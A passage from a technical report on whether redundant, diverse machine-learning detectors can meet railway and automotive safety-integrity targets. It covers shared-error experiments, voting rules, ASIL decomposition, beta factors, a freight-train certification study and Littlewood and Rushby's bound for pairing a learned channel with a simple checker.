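According to the correct formula, giving B its own view lowers the joint failure rate whenever α is greater than *f*_B, meaning the models share more errors than chance would produce. If the two models never shared an error, a second view would raise the joint failure rate, because B might be wrong on its own view when A was wrong on the other.

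For the train, if α = 0.025, the second camera repeats 85% of the first's misses, and each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, then *q* is 0.021, about 18 times the limit of 0.0012. When misses are rare, *q* is close to α × β, so reaching the limit with this α would need β below about 0.01. Two cameras on the front of one train would have a much higher β.

Even this is optimistic, because the first case assumes that B is wrong on a fraction α of the views that A gets wrong, whatever the object. An obstacle that A misses from two positions is probably a hard one, so B is more likely than usual to miss it. This is the same effect that the difficulty function describes, applied to views. Suppose seven in ten of A's misses are hard objects, which A misses from both cameras and B misses 60% of the time. The other three are borderline. A also misses half of them from the second camera, and B misses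 10%. Then α is 0.45 and β is 0.85, so the formula gives a *q* of about 0.38. Counting the two kinds of object separately gives about 0.44.

### When three models beat one

Machida's digit experiment also tests majority voting. The convolutional network got 109 digits wrong, the random forest 293 and a support vector machine (an older method that separates classes by a boundary) 296. If their errors had been independent, at least two models would have been wrong on about 15 digits. At least two were wrong on 193, so the vote did worse than the convolutional network alone.

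A vote can differ from the best model's answer in only two situations. It corrects the best model when that model alone is wrong, and it overrules the best model when the other two are both wrong. So three models beat the best one only if

(inputs that only the best model gets wrong) > (inputs that both the others get wrong and the best gets right)

For the digits, the numbers are 20 and 104, and the difference accounts exactly for the 84 extra errors. Machida's formula counts any two wrong answers as a failure. But if two models misread a digit differently, the voter has no majority, so it would output somewhat fewer wrong answers than the formula counts.

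Three neural networks came closer. The deeper network, the best of them, made 89 errors, and the published totals imply that the majority vote made 90. The vote corrected 26 of the best network's errors but misclassified 27 digits that network had got right. If the three networks' errors had been independent, the vote would have been expected to make four errors.

Nogueira and colleagues' measure for programs is the share of the gain expected from independence that voting delivers, relative to the average model. The first digit vote scores about 18%, but a railway that already knew which detector was best would have done worse by voting than by using that detector alone.

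The three neural networks did better on coverage, since all three were wrong on only 29 digits, about a third as many as the best network misread. At least one network was right on nearly every digit, but majority voting discarded some of those correct answers. When the networks give three different answers, a digit reader has no basis for picking the right one, but an obstacle detector can at least act on a report from any channel.

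### Merging detections and abstaining

Detectors produce lists of boxes, so a voter first has to decide which boxes refer to the same object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses a procedure from earlier work that pools all the boxes, groups those that have the same class and overlap enough, and then applies one of three rules.

- **Accept any** (the "affirmative" method) keeps every group, even if only one detector found the object.
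- **Majority** ("consensus") keeps a group if at least half the detectors contributed to it.
- **Unanimous** keeps a group only if all of them did.

For a train, accepting any detection is one-out-of-N voting, and requiring unanimity is N-out-of-N. If a majority means at least half of the detectors, then with two detectors one is enough, and the majority rule is the same as accepting any detection. With four detectors, the majority rule requires two. If two detectors both find a person but their boxes overlap less than the threshold, the software counts two separate detections, each from one detector, and a unanimous rule discards both.

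A voter can also *abstain*, giving no output when the models disagree. Suppose a system answers only when the convolutional network and the random forest agree. Both models are wrong on 82 digits, so the system gives at most 82 wrong answers, compared with 109 for the network alone. But it also gives no answer on 211 digits that the network would have read correctly, up to about eight for each error it avoids.

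Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, found that abstaining can make two models look better than three. They trained three well-known networks on German traffic signs, with accuracies of 92% to 96%. On average, 37% of the errors made by the less accurate network in a pair were shared by the other, a measure that isn't directly comparable with Machida's α. In their model of a system whose parts are sometimes damaged, two networks reached a reliability of 0.967 and three reached 0.953. The pair scored higher because the calculation doesn't count abstaining as a failure, and Wen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't hold where abstaining is unsafe.

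The table of results gives 0.989 for three undamaged networks, 0.882 for two undamaged and one damaged, and 0.927 for three damaged. The rise from 0.882 to 0.927 is implausible, because more damage should not help. The cause seems to be an extra factor of the error rate in the formula for three networks that are alike. The general formula quoted earlier in the paper gives 0.947 for three undamaged networks and 0.799 for three damaged ones, so the results fall as damage increases. It also puts three undamaged networks below the best single network, AlexNet, at 0.960, much as in Machida's digits. The correction would widen the lead of two networks over three.

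The effect of abstaining depends on what the vehicle does next. If a train brakes whenever its detectors disagree about an obstacle, abstaining is equivalent to the "accept any" rule and causes the same unnecessary stops. If the train continues as before, a disagreement about a person on the track has the same effect as a miss.

### Seven detectors in a simulated town

Nagao and Machida extend coverage and certainty from whole images to objects. For each image, they collect every real object and every false alarm, compute the proportion that all the models got wrong (for coverage) or that at least one model got wrong (for certainty), and average over the images. This way, a street scene with ten cars doesn't count as a complete failure when each detector overlooks a different car.

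One experiment used images from a car driven through one town in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, and each took 2,000 images. One set-up ran a single detector, YOLOv8n, on up to five cameras. The other ran up to five different detectors on the centre camera. The merged output was scored by mAP (mean average precision), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when detectors find more objects with fewer false alarms.

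| Versions | Coverage, more cameras | Coverage, more models | mAP, more cameras, accept any | mAP, more models, accept any | mAP, more models, majority | mAP, more models, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 90.4% | 0.436 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 86.7% | 93.2% | 0.434 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.0% | 0.406 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
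| 5 | 90.3% | 95.6% | 0.387 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Adding one model covered as many errors as adding four cameras. A second camera covered roughly a fifth of the first one's errors, and a second model covered about half. Certainty fell as versions were added, to 68.7% with five cameras and 62.8% with five models. The mAP also fell as cameras were added, partly because the scoring judged every view against the objects as the centre camera saw them. A box could therefore be right for its own camera but count as misplaced.

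The gains from more models are smaller when compared with the best single detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588 alone. Four models under the accept-any rule also scored 0.588, and the best result in the table was 0.609, from four models with two votes required.

Coverage is an upper bound that no simple rule for combining the models' outputs reaches. It counts a correct detection made by only one model as covered, because a rule could keep it, and a false alarm raised by only one model as covered, because a rule could drop it. But a rule that accepts any model's detection keeps both, and a majority vote of three models drops both. Coverage also combines misses with false alarms, and a railway would want to know the coverage of misses separately.

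Nagao and Machida then added two more YOLO models and tried all 21 pairs and 35 triples. The triple with the highest coverage, 94.65%, combined RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD. Its merged mAP was at most 0.557, below the 0.570 that FCOS scored alone. Across the triples, coverage correlated fairly well with mAP under the accept-any rule (0.72) and less well under unanimity (0.41).

They conclude that detectors with different structures cover more of each other's errors than similar ones, and their highest-scoring combinations support this. The three pairs within the YOLO family covered only 84% to 85%. But SSD's pairs with the YOLO models did no better, at 84% to 86%, even though SSD has a different structure. They advise choosing a third model that has low certainty with both existing models. A weakness of this advice is that a detector that makes many mistakes will have low certainty with every other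 model.

### Restarting damaged models

*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) reports a driving-simulator study of whether a car can drive safely while its models are failing. The car ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 object detector. To imitate memory faults or an attack, the researchers overwrote some of the models' parameters with random values between −100 and 300. On average, a model became damaged after 8 seconds and stopped working completely 16 seconds later. Every 3 seconds, the system restarted one model from a clean copy, which took about half a second. It chose a damaged model two times in three.

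The voter needed two models to agree. When no two did, it gave no output and the car kept its current speed, acceleration and steering.

The car drove eight routes of about 30 seconds, five times each. It collided with another vehicle in none of the 40 runs with restarts and in 33 of the 40 without them. On one route, five runs at each restart interval produced no collisions at 3 seconds, one at 5, two at 7 and three at 9.

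The experiment is good evidence that restarts fix corrupted memory. It provides little evidence about learned errors, since a restart reloads the same parameters along with any gap in their training. It also doesn't isolate the value of having different models. Both conditions used the same three detectors, and the study did not include three identical copies with restarts, which might have done as well against this kind of damage. Forty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7% per run. The runs total only 20 minutes of driving, though faults arrived much faster than in real service.

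### Three networks looking for the track

Detecting whether an object is in a train's way requires first locating the train's own track. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained three networks to mark the pixels of the track ahead. WCID is a small network designed for road lanes, with about 500,000 parameters, and the other two, VGG16-UNet and MobileNet–SegNet, are larger. All three were trained on the same 15,519 images, just over half from a public railway data set and the rest from videos of the Nordland line in Norway.

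The study compared two ways of merging the three networks' answers. *Maximum confidence voting* takes the whole answer of whichever network is most confident. It picked the best of the three answers for 56.9% of the 2,328 test images and the worst for just over 10%. It almost never chose WCID, so the third network contributed almost nothing. *Pixel majority voting* lets the networks vote on each pixel. The result overlapped the true track better than the best single network did on 32% of the images, and better than the middle one on almost 85%. On 13 images it was worse than all three, but never by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

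One picture from a tunnel shows why a network's own confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its output is correct. MobileNet–SegNet found no track, with 100% confidence, so maximum confidence voting chose its output even though the other two networks had found part of the track. The three networks had 25 such overconfident failures in total, and this was the only one that passed the vote.

To fix this, the study multiplies the merged confidence by the average overlap between the networks' answers. A network that finds no track overlaps with neither of the others, so in the tunnel the average could not exceed a third. That is well below the study's threshold of 0.56, so the train would slow down or stop. Raising the threshold filters out more doubtful answers but leaves the train without an answer more often. As the threshold rose above 0.8, most images quickly ended up without one.

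The adjusted score would not reveal a mistake that all three networks shared, such as following the wrong branch at a switch. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because all three learned from the same labels. The test was unlikely to find them because its images came from the Norwegian line that had also supplied training images, most showed simple scenes, and the researchers tuned both thresholds on the test images. They recommend trying separate training data and other sensors next.

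### Different structures, same training data

By the usual definition, networks with different structures are diverse versions even if they were trained on the same images. Many experiments on learned redundancy use this arrangement because it is the easiest to set up. For instance, *Model Fusion* (Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, 2018), a study of steering, describes its three networks as independently designed, but all three use data from one self-driving competition.

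Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann ran the broadest test of the idea. They compared sixteen standard convolutional networks, all trained on the large public image collection ImageNet, with people who classified the same pictures. The pictures were line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' errors agreed with each other more than people's errors did, whatever the networks' structure. A recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary one.

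The networks' errors had little in common with people's, and on the line drawings and the pictures with swapped textures, the two agreed about as often as chance would produce. Klein and colleagues re-examined a larger set of such comparisons with confidence intervals. They still found a gap between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise. For a railway, this suggests that a driver watching the line may be a more useful partner for a detector than a second network trained on the same pictures, at least while trains still have drivers.

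Sharing a pretrained base is a milder form of the same problem. In Nagao and Machida's experiment, RetinaNet and FCOS find objects by different methods, but both start with ResNet-50, a network that extracts image features for the rest of the detector. RetinaNet was the most accurate detector when tested alone, yet it was FCOS's worst partner, with a coverage of 91.3%. FCOS's best partner was SSD, the least accurate detector, with a coverage of 92.9%. This is what one would expect from a shared base, but the difference is small, and RetinaNet did nearly as well with FCOS as with any other partner. The standard versions of all seven detectors also come with parameters trained on the same public dataset, COCO. If the study used those parameters, none of its pairs had separate training data.

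Models that share data do differ enough to be useful. If a second detector repeats half of the first one's misses (*q* = 0.5), as the digit networks did, the pair misses half as many obstacles as the first detector alone. But for the freight train, that still leaves the miss rate about 400 times too high. Better detectors won't necessarily lower *q*, because as training removes the easy misses, the obstacles still missed are increasingly those that every model finds hard.

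### What test sets and simulators cannot show about rare inputs

To support the limit of 0.0012 on *q* at 95% confidence, an assessor needs about 2,500 obstacles that one detector missed, all of which the other detected. If the first detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the test needs about 2.5 million obstacles. In Machida's digit test, the convolutional network made 109 errors. Even if a second model had classified all 109 digits correctly, the assessor could only have concluded that the models share fewer than about 3% of errors, a bound more than 20 times the limit. In the traffic-sign test, adding the dense network covered all the stop signs that the convolutional network misread, but the test had only 45 signs.

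A simulator can generate millions of obstacles, but only of the kinds that somebody has modelled. If nobody modelled a tarpaulin, the test cannot show whether both detectors miss tarpaulins. Simulated images can also make the overlap between the detectors' failures look larger or smaller than it is. Two detectors trained on photographs may fail on the same unrealistic textures, which overstates the overlap. The simulator may also leave out conditions that would make both fail, such as low sun and wet lenses, which understates it. Nagao and Machida's 2,000 frames come from video, so they provide far fewer independent cases.

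Engineers can collect misses more efficiently by running one detector over years of recorded footage than by waiting for them to occur. They can then run the other detector on the obstacles the first one overlooked. To find those obstacles, they need a separate record of what was on the track, such as LiDAR data or drivers' reports, because the detector's own log doesn't show what it missed. The second detector's output is not enough, because it omits any obstacle that both detectors missed.

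Klein and colleagues recommend a similar approach for measuring κ, with test images chosen so that the reference gets about half of them right. For a train, a few thousand images of small, dark and half-hidden obstacles would be enough to measure the overlap on difficult obstacles. To convert that into a rate per hour, the railway would also need to know how often each kind of obstacle appears on its lines, and nobody has counted the rarest kinds.

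## How much assurance credit redundancy earns

*Assurance credit* is a reduction in the evidence or rigour an assessor requires, granted because of some feature of the design, such as a second channel. A railway that fits a second detector pays for another model, another computer and another round of tests, so it would like credit in return. This credit can be worth a lot. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki cite an expert estimate that moving software from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double its development cost. If so, two channels at SIL 2 would cost about as much as one at SIL 3.

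Redundancy earns no assurance credit by default. When software performs safety functions with different safety integrity levels, IEC 61508 requires developers to build all of it to the highest level unless they show that the functions are independent.

### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has the most explicit scheme for crediting redundancy. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that engineers give each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and that requirements derived from the goal inherit its level. *ASIL decomposition* then lets engineers meet one requirement with two elements, each built to a lower level, if the elements are sufficiently independent.

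| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | B(D) and B(D); C(D) and A(D); D(D) and QM(D) |
| C | B(C) and A(C); C(C) and QM(C) |
| B | A(B) and A(B); B(B) and QM(B) |
| A | A(A) and QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original level. QM stands for quality management, meaning ordinary good development without the standard's safety measures.

The lower level applies only to the work on each element. Engineers still have to integrate the pair and justify the elements' independence at the original level, and the limit on random hardware failures does not change. Each element must also satisfy the original requirement by itself, so one cannot, for instance, watch the left side of the road while the other watches the right. Two boards running the same program do not normally qualify for the lower level.

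### Dependent failures and the beta factor

To show independence, engineers carry out a *dependent failure analysis*, which looks for common-cause failures and *cascading failures*. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes the other to fail, as when a crashed program floods a shared network with messages. The engineers examine everything that couples the two elements, including power, clocks, memory, input signals, parts of the same type, heat, and shared tools and staff. They either remove each coupling or show that its failure leads to a safe state.

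Most of this is routine for two detectors on separate boards. The training images, the labels and the definition of an obstacle are harder to deal with. Two detectors that do the same job will always share some of these, and listing them does not show how many misses they cause.

IEC 61508 puts a number on dependence. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that strike the other channel too. If each channel fails on a fraction *p* of demands,

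P(both fail) ≈ β × *p* + [(1 − β) × *p*]²

Two sensors that each fail on 1 demand in 100 would both fail on 1 in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. With a β of 5%, they both fail on about 6 in 10,000, and about 5 of those 6 failures have a shared cause. Engineers can choose β using an annex to Part 6 of the standard, which has them score the design on separation, diversity, complexity, maintenance, training and environmental testing. The total score gives a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process their readings.

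The annex covers only hardware-related causes, and even its lowest β, 0.5%, is too high for the freight train. At that value, two detectors that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 would both miss an obstacle about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, five times the tolerable rate. To meet that rate, the pair would need a β of about 0.02%. In Machida's experiment, neural networks trained on the same digits repeated about half of each other's errors.

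### Decomposition with two learned channels

Suppose a carmaker has an ASIL D requirement to detect people on the road and proposes to meet it with two learned detectors, each developed to ASIL B(D). Its argument relies on five claims.

*Each detector can do the whole job alone.* A conventional program can satisfy this claim by design, since any remaining bug is a departure from its specification. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 is working as trained, so if the requirement is to detect everybody, neither detector satisfies it. The carmaker could let each detector miss 1 person in 1,000, but decomposition lowers only the rigour of the work and does not allow a weaker requirement.

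The measures for ASIL B may not give useful confidence in a learned detector. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of ISO 26262's software methods remain usable for machine learning, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half the verification methods still apply without a specification, and about a quarter apply when there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation. A network that detects people has both problems, so it is unclear what miss rate an assessor should expect from a detector built to ASIL B, or how much lower the rate would be at ASIL D.

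For hardware faults, the carmaker can support the claim that the detectors are sufficiently independent by separating their boards, power supplies and networks. For learned errors, the common cause is often the input itself, because separately built models tend to find the same inputs difficult. For example, both detectors may struggle to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, even if their hardware is separate.

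Two elements at ASIL B add up to ASIL D. This makes sense for unrelated hardware faults, because their rates multiply. Software levels have no failure rate attached, so the credit for software rests on a judgement that two careful teams are unlikely to leave the same dangerous bug in programs that may have no dangerous bugs at all. Both detectors, however, certainly make errors, so the carmaker needs to measure how far those errors overlap.

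Combining the detectors does not make the car miss more people if it brakes whenever either one reports a person. But frequent false alarms would tempt engineers to require both to agree, and the car would then miss more people than it would with one detector.

Independence is the weakest claim, and proposals for learned redundancy seldom test it. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, know of no way other than decomposition to lower a learned component's integrity level after the hazard analysis, so they expect that each redundant component may need the measures of the original level. ISO 26262 generally treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because it is so unlikely. As another kind of credit, they suggest treating simultaneous errors in three learned components the same way, provided that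 the components differ in model, data and development team.

Each component would also have to detect its own faults and shut itself down. A damaged processor can do this, but nothing indicates a fault when a detector misses a tarpaulin. Using three components does not by itself make a system safe either. In the worked example where some obstacles are harder to detect than others, three train detectors all missed the same obstacle more than a thousand times as often as independent detectors would.

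Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building the redundancy into one large network. Separate branches for the camera, LiDAR and other inputs feed a shared internal representation, and they liken the branches to the independent subsystems of ASIL decomposition. Everything after the branches is shared, so the redundancy gives no protection against an error there. In their implementation, software projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image and a single network reads the combined picture, which leaves little that could be independent. They leave verifying independence to future work.

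### What standards and regulators allow

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, provides the general guidance but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. It describes three arrangements for a learned component: a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects danger, a supervisor that keeps the outputs within safe limits, and redundant learned components with a voter.

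An earlier draft ranked the three arrangements. In that draft, according to the slides *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), designers would use redundant models when they had neither a backup nor known safe limits, and would then add a safety reserve. The published text drops this condition and states that any one of the three is sufficient. The draft gave better advice because, of the three, only redundant models depend on learned components compensating for each other's errors.

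The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, recommends in its clause on redundancy that redundancy be combined with diversity. It lists eight sources of diversity: teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and the type of AI. Separate labelling rules are useful because components trained on different data can still share errors that come from using the same rules.

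The TR 5469 clause is too optimistic. It describes independently trained models as "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases", which Machida's digit test contradicts. For a safety argument that relies on redundancy, it suggests using simulation to demonstrate that the networks have no common-cause failures. But simulation covers only the situations that somebody modelled. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the driverless-train project safe.trAIn could not demonstrate that it had dealt sufficiently with the gap between synthetic and real data, or with unreliable behaviour in corner cases. TR 5469 also does not specify how much diversity is enough, or what reduction in rigour it would justify.

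Aviation regulators are more definite. Ordinary practice under ARP4754 gives credit for architecture, so two independently developed level B items can together perform a function that would otherwise need level A. But EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow this credit inside a learned component, and the FAA gave Collins' cruise-level network no credit for being part of a larger program. An applicant therefore gets no credit just for surrounding a model with other software. A conventional backup outside the component could still earn credit, but the applicant would presumably have to show that it covers the model's errors.

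Railway rules are stricter still about redundancy. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy as a way to fail safely only for random hardware faults. Zeller and Schnitzer write that EN 50126, the general railway safety standard, does not address learned models, and that the newer software standard EN 50716 discusses them only abstractly, in an annex.

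### The freight-train study

Gleirscher and colleagues examined whether a driverless freight train could meet the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour with cameras alone. They considered only speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure rates for higher speeds. Even at the best rate they thought realistic, 1 miss in 50, a single learned channel facing two obstacles a day would miss about 1.7 × 10⁻³ per hour, roughly 17,000 times the limit.

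Their basic module therefore pairs a neural network with conventional image processing, though they would also accept two differently trained networks. The voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and a fault if the two disagree for long. Fog or a sandstorm can blind both cameras, so each channel has to recognise when its image is unusable, and a warning from either one stops the train.

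The module's estimated failure rate depends on two statistical procedures. Engineers use the first to look for kinds of obstacle that the network misses. They sort the images that the network calls obstacles into classes, putting two images in the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's answer along the way. They then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. Next, they suppose that there is one more class, which the network misses, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an example of it. If that many draws produce none, they conclude that the class does not exist.

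Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this procedure to simply counting misses, which needs very large samples. It is hard to see how the procedure could work with smaller ones. If the missed class makes up 1 obstacle in 1,000, any random test needs about 3,000 draws to be 95% sure of finding it. The procedure also cannot find a kind of obstacle that is absent from the database.

The other procedure tests whether the channels are independent. For each image, software identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. If they are not, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels' misses are independent and multiply the miss rates.

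Two channels that rely on different pixels can still miss the same obstacles. One might recognise a person by the head and the other by the legs, and both could miss somebody in dark clothes at dusk. A test that compares pixels could also reject a pair that works properly, because two good detectors looking at a car on a level crossing should both rely on the pixels that show the car. At the error rates in the study, engineers could test the misses directly. If each channel misses 4% of 10,000 obstacles, independent channels should both miss about 16. A count of 50 would show that they are not independent, and would give the module's miss rate as 0.5% without multiplying the channels' rates.

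With a miss rate of 4% per channel and independence, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues put this at 6 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, but their own figures of 0.0016 and two obstacles a day give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip does not affect their final result. Since one module is more than a thousand times too unreliable, they combine three, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The rate is then

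(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ misses per hour

This is about 300 times better than the limit, and the study concludes that such a system is already certifiable. The calculation treats all six channels as independent, but the pixel test, as described, compares only the two channels within a module. The 300-fold margin also leaves little room for misses shared between modules. The first module misses 1 obstacle in 625, and the system exceeds the limit if more than about 1 in 1,300 of those obstacles are also missed by both other modules. One kind of object that every camera fails to detect could be enough to cause this. Any of the six channels can also stop the train with a false alarm, and the study does not estimate how often that would happen.

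EN 50129 gives no credit for redundancy against learned errors, so Gleirscher and colleagues propose approval under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets an applicant include such errors in the failure model. Switching standards solves the legal problem, but the applicant still has to show that the channels fail independently.

### The cost of proving independence

Assuming that the train's two detectors miss obstacles independently greatly reduces the testing needed. Without that assumption, showing at 95% confidence that the pair misses at most 1 obstacle in a million takes about 3 million obstacles without a joint miss. A hundred trains that each meet two obstacles a day would need 41 years to encounter that many. If the assessor accepts independence, each detector only has to be shown to miss at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 obstacles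 without a miss. Both detectors can be tested on the same obstacles, so the fleet needs 15 days.

These figures make the route with less testing look slightly better than it is. An assessor who is 95% sure of each detector's rate may be only 90% sure that both rates hold. Testing each detector on about 3,700 obstacles would restore that to 95%. A detector that truly misses 1 in 1,000 also has only a 5% chance of detecting all of 3,000 obstacles. The railway would do better to test each detector on 20,000 obstacles, which would let it pass with up to 12 misses.

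An assessment can treat two detectors as partly independent. The table assumes that the first detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and that the second detects every obstacle the first missed in the test. The claim about *q*, the chance that the second detector misses an obstacle the first has missed, is at 95% confidence.

| What the assessor accepts about *q* | Obstacles needed | Time for 100 trains | Misses per hour, at most | Level reached |
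|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*q* could be 1) | 3,000 | 15 days | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| At most 0.1 | 30,000 | 5 months | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| At most 0.01 | 300,000 | 4 years | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| At most 0.0012 | 2.5 million | 34 years | 10⁻⁷ | Limit of SIL 3 |
| Independence, without a test | 3,000 | 15 days | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |

Each further level requires about ten times as much evidence. Measuring the overlap closely enough for SIL 3 takes nearly as many obstacles as testing the pair directly, so splitting the system into two channels does not by itself reduce the testing needed. The last row requires less testing only because of the assumption, which experiments with both programs and trained models give good reason to doubt. A pair of learned detectors could reach SIL 1 if they really do differ, but the pairs of digit classifiers, with a *q* of about a half or more, would not have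 reached it.

### Pairing a learned channel with a simple checker

Multiplying two small probabilities can also be justified without requiring two fallible channels to fail independently. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a pair of channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complicated and certainly has faults, while channel B is so simple that it may have none. They call B *possibly perfect*, meaning it may never fail in the way that matters, however long it runs.

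Their model case is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults, so the system was required to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and did much less. It could shut down the reactor without software, and engineers could plausibly argue that its design was faultless.

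Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
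3. Whether B has a fault was settled when its engineers finished it and does not change from one demand to the next. If *p*_A is known, learning that B is imperfect makes A no more likely to fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels is invalid because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. Here the second factor concerns whether B's design is perfect, which doesn't depend on how hard the demand is.

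For the train, *p*_B replaces *q*. A learned detector with a miss rate of 0.001 and a checker that is perfect with 99.9% probability together miss at most 1 obstacle in a million, within the freight train's limit. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the bound is 1 in 100,000, enough for SIL 2. A railway would need millions of obstacles to establish a small *q*, but it can support a small *p*_B by writing a precise specification, proving that a short program meets it, and testing the program without a failure. However, a figure such as 99.9% is still a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby thought that regulators might accept high confidence in perfection, given enough evidence, but not certainty.

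An assessor also does not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and doubts about them can go together. If the engineers misunderstood what the train must stop for, both channels are probably worse than they seem. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that something has defeated both channels completely, and treating the remaining doubts as unrelated. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

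With *p*_A and *p*_B at 0.001, the freight train's limit allows a *C* of only about 1 in 5 million, which no assessor could defend. That figure is stricter than necessary, though, because a mistake such as leaving tarpaulins off the list would make the channels fail only when a tarpaulin appeared. If tarpaulins are 1 obstacle in 10,000, the limit allows a doubt of about 1 in 500. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may have faults but would hardly ever fail because of them. Dependence between the assessor's doubts is still a problem in that case.

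### Where such a checker can be built

A channel that uses no machine learning can still be known to be imperfect. The conventional image-processing channel in the freight-train design misses obstacles at about the same rate as the neural network. It is certainly imperfect, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound equals the miss rate of the learned channel alone.

The checker needs a job that engineers can specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki call one suitable arrangement a *safety envelope*. To avoid collisions, a car only needs to distinguish objects from empty road, a task that engineers may be able to specify fully. A programmed detector looks for any object, while the learned one identifies pedestrians so that the car can anticipate their movements. This resembles ISO 26262's split into D(D) and QM(D), with the checker at the original level and the learned component under ordinary quality management.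 Morikawa and Matsubara describe the same division, with a monitor that takes over the learned component's level.

Littlewood and Rushby mention similar pairs elsewhere, including simple monitors on some aircraft that watch a complex subsystem and trigger a recovery, and a hardware core in some pacemakers that backs up more complicated software. These checkers test a few well-defined quantities. Building one for a long-range camera is much harder, because there may be no simple rule that separates a distant person from a shadow.

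A train could carry a LiDAR and a short program that brakes for anything solid above a certain height between the rails. The program might be perfect, but a claim of perfection has to cover the whole channel, including what the sensor can detect. A flat tarpaulin might lie below the height limit, and heavy rain could hide an object or look like one. The checker also has to detect obstacles far enough ahead for the train to stop. A train needs roughly a kilometre to stop from 160 km/h, but because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the same braking would stop it from 40 km/h in about 60 metres. A railway could therefore claim more for the checker on slow lines, in yards and near stations than on fast main lines.

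Each channel must also have its own sensor processing. Littlewood and Rushby point to a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330's software, which had no diverse backup, failed to filter out false spikes in sensor data. If the learned detector and the checker both received an image from the same faulty filter, neither could correct the other.

A checker's value also depends on which decisions it can override. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of a train that reads signals with a learned detector. Without protection, the detector reported so many nonexistent stop signals that the train stopped early and made no progress. The researchers added a checker that accepted only detections that passed a separate test. In their simple environment, it rejected every false detection but also a significant number of correct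 ones. Combining the checker with a safety shield, which restricts the train's actions, gave worse results than the shield alone.

If the check rejects a genuine stop signal, the train can run past it. The researchers also tried exempting stop signals from the check. Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies only to a checker that can add a reason to brake. If the checker can also cancel one, the railway has to show separately that the checker never cancels a genuine stop.

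## Safety cases for copied models compared with conventional ones

A railway that has chosen its detectors, voter and checker has test reports for each trained model, comparisons of the deployed copies with the originals, results from tests that inject hardware faults, and some measurement of how often both channels miss the same obstacle. None of these shows by itself that the train is safe, so the safety case has to connect them.

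### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

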